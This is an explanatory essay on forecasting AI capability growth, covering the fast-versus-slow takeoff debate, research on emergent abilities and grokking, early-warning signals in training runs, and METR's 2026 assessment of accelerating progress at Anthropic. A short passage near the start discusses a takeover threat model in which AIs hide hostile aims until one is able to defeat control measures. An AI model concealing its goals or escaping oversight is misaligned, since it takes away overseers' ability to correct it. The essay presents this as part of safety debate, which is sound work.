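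Extra computing power explains only part of the jump in Go programs. Christiano thought that AlphaGo's successor was seven to ten stones ahead of the earlier trend, and that extra computing power accounted for about three of them. The rest, which is most of the jump, came from better methods.

A forecaster who knows how ability rises with effort can estimate how large the next rise will be, but to predict when it will happen, they also need to know when someone will pay for that effort. Outsiders may not find out about a large training run until it is over. Even if ability rises smoothly with effort, that relationship doesn't tell them how long they have to pass a law or prepare a defence.

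### The argument since 2025

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (FOOM is slang for explosive self-improvement) is an online discussion that collects reactions from several critics. The philosopher Will MacAskill thought sudden large leaps now looked unlikely. He expected AI that can automate AI research to take months or years to become superintelligent, while Yudkowsky had once considered days or seconds. People could use those months or years to align each system with help from the one before.

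Yudkowsky's reply, as the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described it, is that however gradual progress is, it must at some point pass from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can. One commenter said this might matter because, if AIs have been hiding hostile aims all along, the first version able to take over is also the first real test of every method used to control them. If those methods failed, people wouldn't get to try again.

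Christiano agreed that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but he denied that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. We can't decide between these two claims by showing that ability rises smoothly, because any curve that rises far enough crosses into danger. How much people can learn from earlier experiments depends on whether weaker AIs fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

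Another commenter compared the problem to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Although the seals could only hold back the hot gas or fail to, engineers had found damaged seals after earlier launches, so the disaster had milder precursors. Managers launched anyway. The case supports Christiano's view that there can be warnings, but also Yudkowsky's doubt that people will act on them.

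A commenter on Kulveit's essay argued that continuity helps little if AI becomes able to kill everyone before it becomes useful enough to protect them. Kulveit hoped to avoid this by ensuring that no single AI could ever kill everyone, just as a growing economy needn't have one owner. The commenter doubted that defences against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and every other threat would all be ready in time.

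About eight years after Christiano's essay, people were still arguing online about whether the takeoff had begun. One participant thought it had, because AI was already speeding up programming and mathematics. Another replied that Christiano had predicted a transformed economy before the most powerful AI arrived, and that no transformation was visible in world output. If AI became vastly more capable within the next few years, world output would not have time for a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's definition.

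## Do AI models gain abilities suddenly, or only appear to?

Kulveit's plan to stop a training run at the first sign of trouble works only if such a sign appears. Researchers have looked for such signs mainly in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts, falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, pointed out that scores on particular tasks can follow very different curves. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from those.

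One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Flat scores also led people to underestimate what larger models could do. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and the same suspected flaw, later did better than guessing.

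These records can't show a true jump, because the gaps between model sizes are too large. PaLM came in three sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei allowed that scores might rise smoothly if someone trained models of every size in between. He thought the pattern would still matter, because no one could predict the rise from the flat part of the curve.

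### Ten right answers in a row

In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that harsh scoring can create such jumps. A model usually earns a point on an addition problem only if it gets every digit right. If a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰.

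| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between 0.80 and 0.95, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a fifth, while the success rate rises more than fivefold. Small tests make the jump look sharper. At 0.50 the model solves about one problem in a thousand, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 problems.

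Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, scores improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but added many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in simple networks that compress and rebuild images. These networks improve gradually with size, but they seem to gain the ability suddenly if an image counts as rebuilt only when the error is below a chosen cut-off.

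In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. This figure is weaker evidence than the experiments, because it depends partly on how many of the tests used those methods.

If scoring were the whole explanation, forecasting would be fairly easy. Suppose the error rate per step halves with each tenfold increase in computing power. A developer whose model scores 0.80 per step could then predict 0.90 and 0.95 for the next two models, and success rates of 35% and 60% on the whole task. But Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict exact-match scores from smoother ones in this way. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested this may be because we often don't know how to divide a task into predictable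 steps until we have solved it.

### When only the whole answer counts

Wei also defended the harsh scores. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is not much use even though it is close. Barak compared the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as they cross that threshold, so the sudden effect is real.

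Which score matters depends on how people use the model. If a user can check each answer and try again, a model that succeeds 11% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about 90% of the time. On such tasks, a model becomes useful well before its single-attempt score is high. If a single failure is costly, as in surgery, even a 60% success rate may be far too low.

Some jumps remain when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two broad multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, at many stages of training. Both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the correct answer began to improve only once the models' overall loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025)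 reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, writing that their results should not be taken to mean that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### The slow part of grokking

Abilities can also appear abruptly during the training of a single model. In 2022, researchers reported an example, known as grokking, in small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. The networks sometimes got every training example right early on but did badly on new examples until much later, when they suddenly mastered those too.

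Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. The network learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 makes 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it rose to nearly 100%.

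By then the network had a general method. It turned each number into rotations around a circle, at five different frequencies, and added the rotations. It did no better than guessing when the researchers removed those five frequencies from its calculations, and slightly better than before when they removed everything else.

This gave them two ways to track the network's hidden progress. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies, so it measures how well the general method works by itself. Excluded loss removes only those frequencies, so it measures how well the network does without that method. Both changed continuously before the leap in test accuracy. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general method alongside its memories, and finally lost the memories because training penalised large parameters. Test accuracy leapt during this last stage, after the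 general method had formed.

Nanda and colleagues therefore showed that grokking is a gradual process with a sudden result. But they found the five frequencies by studying a fully trained network, so their measures explain the sudden improvement afterwards and couldn't have predicted it the first time. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes a similar build-up in models that see each example only once and so don't memorise the examples first.

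Researchers have since looked for warning signs that don't require knowing the network's method. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks an internal measure of disorder that falls towards a critical value before grokking. Forecasts of when grokking would happen, based on this measure, came within 20% of the right answer about 12,000 steps in advance on average, or roughly half the training budget. The measure explained only about half the variation in the time remaining. A forecaster mid-run also couldn't tell when the error had fallen below 20%, because that requires knowing when grokking will happen.

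*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) proposes an alarm that goes off when a geometric measure rises to ten times its early level. When training is slow, this happens within the first 3–5% of the run. Such an early alarm would be very useful if it rarely went off in runs that never grok, but the paper doesn't settle how often that happens. The entropy forecasts leave the same question open for their own measure, because their formula was fitted only to runs that did grok. Boettiger and Hastings found the same problem in simulated populations, where warning signs looked reliable if one studied only the populations that collapsed.

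Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, shows that a signal can misleadingly appear to predict grokking. One signal, computed without the correct answers, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In new runs, it also produced alarms when grokking never occurred. It had mostly been distinguishing the runs the experimenter had altered from the rest.

### A smooth curve made of jumps

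In grokking, gradual changes inside a network produce a sudden jump in its score. The reverse can also happen, with many sudden gains adding up to a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggested that a language model's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills are useful in many texts and others in very few. Suppose that the chance of needing the k-th most common skill is proportional to

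k^(−(α + 1))

where α is a positive constant, and that models learn the most common skills first. The avoidable loss of a model with n skills then comes from all the skills it still lacks. Adding up their frequencies from n onwards gives a total proportional to n^(−α), which is a smooth power law like those seen in real models.

To test the idea, they trained networks on 500 puzzles at once. In each puzzle, the task was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles differed in which three digits mattered and in how often they came up, with α set to 0.4. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped steeply, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

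Average loss therefore gives almost no warning that a model is about to learn a particular skill. With α at 0.4, learning the n-th skill removes about 0.4/n of the remaining avoidable loss, which is only 0.4% for the hundredth skill. But performance changes completely on the examples that need that skill. The smooth trend is the sum of these events, so extending it predicts how much the model will learn but not which skills it will learn.

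One way to forecast a jump is to use the quantization model's assumption that the training time for a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is useful. A skill that is useful a tenth as often should then take ten times as long to learn. A forecaster would need to identify the skill and count its uses beforehand, which is easy for invented puzzles and hard for something like deception. The predicted timing may also be wrong, because *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps, though it predicts well how fast loss falls with model size.

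Real language models fit the theory only partly. Michaud and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters by their count, on about 10 million tokens. For a few tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting most tokens draws on many skills, each of which helps a little. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) instead proposes that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the quantization model to describe how models improve when new training text is scarce.

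### The same training, different results

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determines things like the starting values of the parameters.

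At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. The split remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous score. Increasing size did bring one sudden change, as successful models first appeared when the networks reached three layers, well below the size at which most models succeeded.

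For example, suppose that five model sizes have success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing failures up to some size and successes from then on. Another developer might see the same jump at a different size. Both would probably conclude that they had found the size at which the ability appears, although the success rate rises by the same amount at each step.

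Zhao and colleagues also tried larger models. In each of 80 runs, they reset the final attention layer and output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and retrained the model on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the runs with the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored close to zero, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored roughly 25% or better in every run. The split mainly reflects whether a model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

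*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar randomness in when abilities appear. The study covered ten training runs for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied between runs of the same size.

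The ability appeared together with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, it immediately gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the model had lacked the ability mainly because it lacked these patterns. But the patterns were copied from a version saved after the jump, so the experiment could not have predicted it. For most of the 143,000 training steps, the model was also saved only once every 1,000 steps, so a change spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

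Forecasters can use the work on random seeds before the jump if they can train many small models. The share that succeed can show that an ability is becoming likely while most models still lack it. But a developer who can afford only one large run has to treat the result as partly luck.

### Forecasts made before the jump

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried to predict when larger models would gain an ability that smaller ones lacked. When they gave small models extra training on a task, known as finetuning, the jump in performance appeared in weaker models, and using more examples moved it to weaker models still. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples, then extrapolated to predict when the jump would occur in models given only a handful of examples in their prompt.

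They made forecasts using models with 3 billion parameters and checked them on models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU and a test of mathematical word problems, they could predict the jump using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power. On two other tests, they needed about half. By comparison, OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but these abilities had already begun to improve in smaller models.

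If a developer's computing power quadrupled every year, a fourfold lead would give a year's notice, a twofold lead six months and a thousandfold lead five years. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a set of hard programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, but the largest version had only 70 billion, so they couldn't check.

Howe made forecasts within individual training runs and tested them more strictly. The ability was induction: if B followed A earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A comes up again. Before gaining this ability, models develop a component that attends to the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed, and induction appeared after anywhere from 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The earlier component gave a median of 975 steps' warning, and the order in which the runs developed it almost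 perfectly matched the order in which they gained induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, because it detected the jump as it happened.

Howe also trained models that could not learn induction, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, so any alarm in these runs was false. Howe then tested the forecasting rule, fixed in advance, on new kinds of runs.

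| Test | Jumps inside the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, new seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 |
| Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The rule still failed when the earlier component had another use. Howe designed a language in which it did, so the component formed even in models that couldn't learn induction, and the rule raised a false alarm in all ten of these runs. In this language, a rule that also required early signs of the behaviour itself raised no false alarms and gave a median of 1,900 steps' warning.

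The last row of the table needed a revised rule because halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, had made the warning 2.3 times as long. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the jump, whether training was fast or slow. The slogan about timescales works fairly well here, since slower training lengthens the warning along with the time to the jump. In the fold model of a collapsing lake, by contrast, the final collapse took about the same time however slowly conditions had changed.

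The revised rule predicts that the jump will come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the training step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,500, this gives an interval 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 under the original rule. The new interval is nearly as wide as the whole range of times in the first 30 runs. The revised rule is therefore most useful when a developer changes the settings and doesn't know how long training will take to produce the ability.

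Howe studied one ability in tiny models and said the method isn't ready for the most advanced ones. Researchers don't know which component comes first for most of the abilities that worry them, and a company usually trains a single very large model, with no blocked runs for comparison. If the 84% figure did carry over, the company would get about 14 days' warning of an ability that appeared after 90 days of training, enough time to stop the run and test the model.

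## Did AI capabilities jump in 2026, or did the trend steepen?

Howe could follow a small model through thousands of training steps, but people outside the AI companies usually see one set of scores for each finished model. These scores come months apart, so people can easily confuse a jump with a faster trend. In April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described Claude Mythos Preview, a new and larger model that scored well above the trend line for the company's earlier models. In November, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's models had been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

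Mythos may have been a one-off step, with progress at the same pace before and after it, or an early point on a steeper trend. Perron faced the same choice between a change in level and a change in slope in American output, but he had more than a decade of data after each break, while there was only a year of data after Mythos.

### Two yardsticks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length, t. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its chance of success, p:

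ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at a task length of 2^(α/β). If t is in minutes, α is 4 and β is 0.8, the time horizon is 32 minutes. The model would have a 69% chance on a 16-minute task and a 31% chance on a 64-minute one.

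According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work by itself. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its time horizon. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

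The Epoch Capabilities Index puts results from many tests on one scale. A single test can distinguish between models only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the tests using item response theory, which estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, through other models whose tests overlap with theirs.

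The index has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain is meaningful only when compared with other gains. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had gained 6 points a year.

Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal to the company, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd guessed that the AECI gives more weight to coding and tasks that take a model many steps, and less to difficult mathematics. If he is right, it is a better guide than the original index to whether AI can speed up AI research, but a worse guide to general ability.

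### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's staff, internal test scores and figures on computing power, and had interviewed about 15 employees. Their main numerical result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, that year's progress would have taken Anthropic roughly two years.

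Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders can examine the published scores but have to trust METR for much of the rest.

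Relying on Anthropic's own account would also have misled them. METR read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### The same total after seven months

Suppose a company's models used to gain 1 unit a year. If a discovery adds a step of 0.5 units at once and progress then continues at the old rate, the total gain after t years is 0.5 + t. If the rate instead rises to 1.9 units a year, with no step, the gain is 1.9t. The two totals are equal when 0.9t = 0.5, after about 6.7 months. The table also includes a mixture of the two, with a step of 0.15 units and a rate of 1.63 units a year, chosen so that all three totals are equal at that point.

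| Time since the change | Step only | Steeper slope only | Small step and steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 6.7 months | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 year | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.50 | 3.80 | 3.41 |

A forecaster who knew only the total gain after seven months could not tell a step from a steeper slope. After two years, the steeper slope is 1.3 units ahead of the step, or about 16 months of progress at the old rate. The gap widens by 0.9 units a year, so the slope matters much more than the step for plans that reach several years ahead.

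The size of the new slope matters too. Over two years, a slope of 1.5 would add 3 units and a slope of 2.8 would add 5.6. A slope of 1.3, the lower of METR's two alternative figures, would add 2.6, hardly more than the step gives. So even someone certain that the trend has steepened can't predict much about 2028 without knowing by how much.

### What the unreleased models add

The case for a jump rests partly on how Mythos was developed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos #3* in April that Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, and that a larger model should score above a trend made up of smaller ones. Anthropic had worked out how to train a model of that size usefully, which a company only has to do once. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. Its next model, Claude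 Opus 4.7, also seemed to fit this account, because Anthropic placed it only about one point above the pre-Mythos trend, within the margin of error.

Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three newer models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, but by November it had not released them. If Mythos had been only a jump, later models of the same kind should have followed a line parallel to the old trend, but these scored too high for that. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepted that the public models alone could support a jump with no change of pace, but thought the internal ones ruled it out.

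Newer data should also help because a one-off step looks smaller as time passes, when the same gain is spread over more months. In the example, the average rate since the step is 2 units a year after six months but only 1.5 after a year. The published estimates rose instead. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its technical document for the model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. But this rise is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

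Evidence against a jump alone does not rule out a jump followed by a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well if the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use Mythos in their work, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay agreed that METR had good evidence against a jump alone, but found it hard to believe that there was no jump at all when Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

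dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and took this to mean that they were different versions of the same underlying models. If that is right, the graph contains fewer independent tests of the new slope than it has points.

A jump in one model can even steepen the trend in others. In dprkay's graph, the Opus models' scores recently rose by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models. These rates can't both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos models. dprkay thought the Opus models might be catching up because Anthropic was using Mythos to train them, a technique known as distillation. If so, part of their fast trend is the delayed effect of a single event. dprkay doubted this was the whole explanation, because the newest Opus model was already close to the Mythos line.

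Errors in the scores make all of these fits uncertain. On Epoch AI's index, the 90% interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that range equals about six months of progress, as much as the step in the example. One model's score can't establish a step of that size, and many different lines could fit the scores of a dozen models. dprkay acknowledged that the true scores might follow one straight line or a smooth exponential.

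### What would keep the trend steep?

The causes offer some further evidence, because a single discovery would raise scores once, while a lasting change in how a company does research would make them rise faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

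If AI is responsible, the slope may steepen again, since each better model can speed up work on the next. METR saw no bottleneck to further progress over the following 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. dprkay suspected that progress had been about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and had only recently become twice as fast. If so, a line with one bend in October 2025 would only roughly approximate a trend that is still steepening.

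Anthropic staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where those using its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the company would work only about twice as fast.

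Some of the people METR interviewed also pointed to causes other than AI. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the report, dprkay counted two who named hiring as one of the most important factors. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic removed from the published text, except for the fact that it wasn't AI. Doubling the company's research staff could raise the slope for a while, but unlike help from AI, the effect would not grow automatically as the models improved.

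On 4 December Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had typically estimated. This is consistent with METR's finding about computing power, but it doesn't show whether capabilities jumped or the trend steepened, because a company can find one large improvement to its algorithms or many small ones.

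### Faster than which trend?

Technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from other companies. He found that Mythos broke the trend for Claude models but not for the best models from all companies. Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on this scale, and Mythos put them narrowly ahead. Todd calculated from Anthropic's original scores that Mythos represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader of his essay pointed out that both conclusions came from the same data.

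Both can be right, because a company that is catching up will improve faster than the leaders. thezvi preferred to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models, since it probably shared the weaknesses that had held down their scores. That comparison is sensible for predicting Anthropic's next model, but the trend line through all companies' models is more relevant for predicting the best AI available from any company, and in April it showed no break.

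Todd's figures put Mythos almost four months ahead of schedule, somewhat less than the step of 0.5 in the example. That is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a discontinuity, even though Mythos prompted months of argument and alarm among people who follow AI.

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on a baseline as well. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. But AI progress in general had already sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster from April 2024 onwards than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting several curves to each of four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven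 by reasoning models.

If both changes of slope are real, forecasts that extended the line from 2023 would have been too low after April 2024, and forecasts that extended Anthropic's newer line would have been too low after October 2025. That is a good reason not to treat the latest slope as permanent.

### Can time horizons settle it?

METR's time horizons offer another check, because METR runs these tests itself on models from several companies. A steady rise on the index corresponds roughly to a constant doubling time for the time horizon, so a steeper rise should appear as a shorter doubling time. METR's published doubling times have indeed become shorter:

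| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, older set of tasks | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023, revised set of tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Update of 20 November 2026 | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

The first three rows come from a post by METR (2026), and the last from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. On a logarithmic graph, the newest trend is 1.2 times as steep as the trend since 2023 and 1.8 times as steep as the trend over the whole record. Only the second ratio is close to the 1.9 at Anthropic. METR also used new, harder tasks for the November update, which complicates the comparison.

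Changing the tasks can by itself make that much difference. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, corrected or removed other tasks, and moved to new testing software. These changes made the trend since 2023 about 26% steeper, which is more than the difference between the last two rows of the table.

Tasks long enough to test the best models were also scarce. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, or 3.7 doublings. Even at one doubling every 3.6 months, those would take more than 13 months, longer than the period since October 2025. Lee therefore raised the possibility that an apparent acceleration was a statistical artefact.

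METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR thought the tasks could still show whether a new model was much more capable than the public ones, but warned against using results in this range for precise comparisons or extrapolation. The interval is too wide to show whether Mythos was on the old trend line, on a steeper one or above both.

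The November update extended the range, and public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks. Later models will be easier to compare with one another as long as those tasks stay in use, but the update won't correct the readings from the spring, when the supposed step took place.

### Ten times longer isn't always ten times harder

Even exact time horizons might misrepresent progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula uses log₂ t, where t is the length of a task, so it assumes that every doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), and fitted its shape to the data.

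The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, which means 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for an AI model than two-minute tasks. Going from a time horizon of three minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

This can make a steady trend look like a jump. Suppose that ability rises by 1 unit a year, and that a tenfold increase in task length normally adds 1 unit of difficulty but adds only 0.2 between three and 30 minutes. The time horizon would then take about ten weeks to rise from three minutes to 30, and a year to rise from 30 minutes to five hours. The models would seem to leap ahead and then slow down on METR's graph, even though their ability was growing at a constant rate.

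The flat stretch can't explain what happened in 2026, because by then the best models had time horizons of many hours. But Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same straight line. If there is another flat stretch above 30 hours, time horizons will rise sharply when models reach it, and if there is a steep one, progress will appear to stall.

Their reanalysis also unexpectedly supports METR's graph. When they plotted each model's estimated ability, α, instead of its time horizon, and adjusted the scale, the result was almost identical to the published graph. METR's straight-line assumption seems to have turned its estimates into a measure of ability across all the tasks. The graph's slope may therefore be a better guide to progress than the hours and minutes on its axis.

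### High scores and ordinary work

Much of the criticism of METR's graph is about the level of AI ability rather than how fast it is rising. In May 2026, after METR published the result for Mythos, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. He also thought that much of the recent improvement came from tools such as code interpreters, which let a model run programs, rather than from larger models.

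METR largely accepts the first two points. It also reports time horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter, and says an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. But it has found very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so a stricter standard would lower the line on a logarithmic graph without making it much flatter. Marcus's point about tools matters more for a forecast, because a company may get a large gain from adding a code interpreter but can't add it again the following year.

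Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. If they took twice as long as they should on every task, every time horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. The trend would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. For example, if people took twice as long as they should on one-hour tasks and four times as long on 16-hour tasks, a measured rise from one hour to 16 hours, which is four doublings, would really be a rise from half an hour to four hours, which is three.

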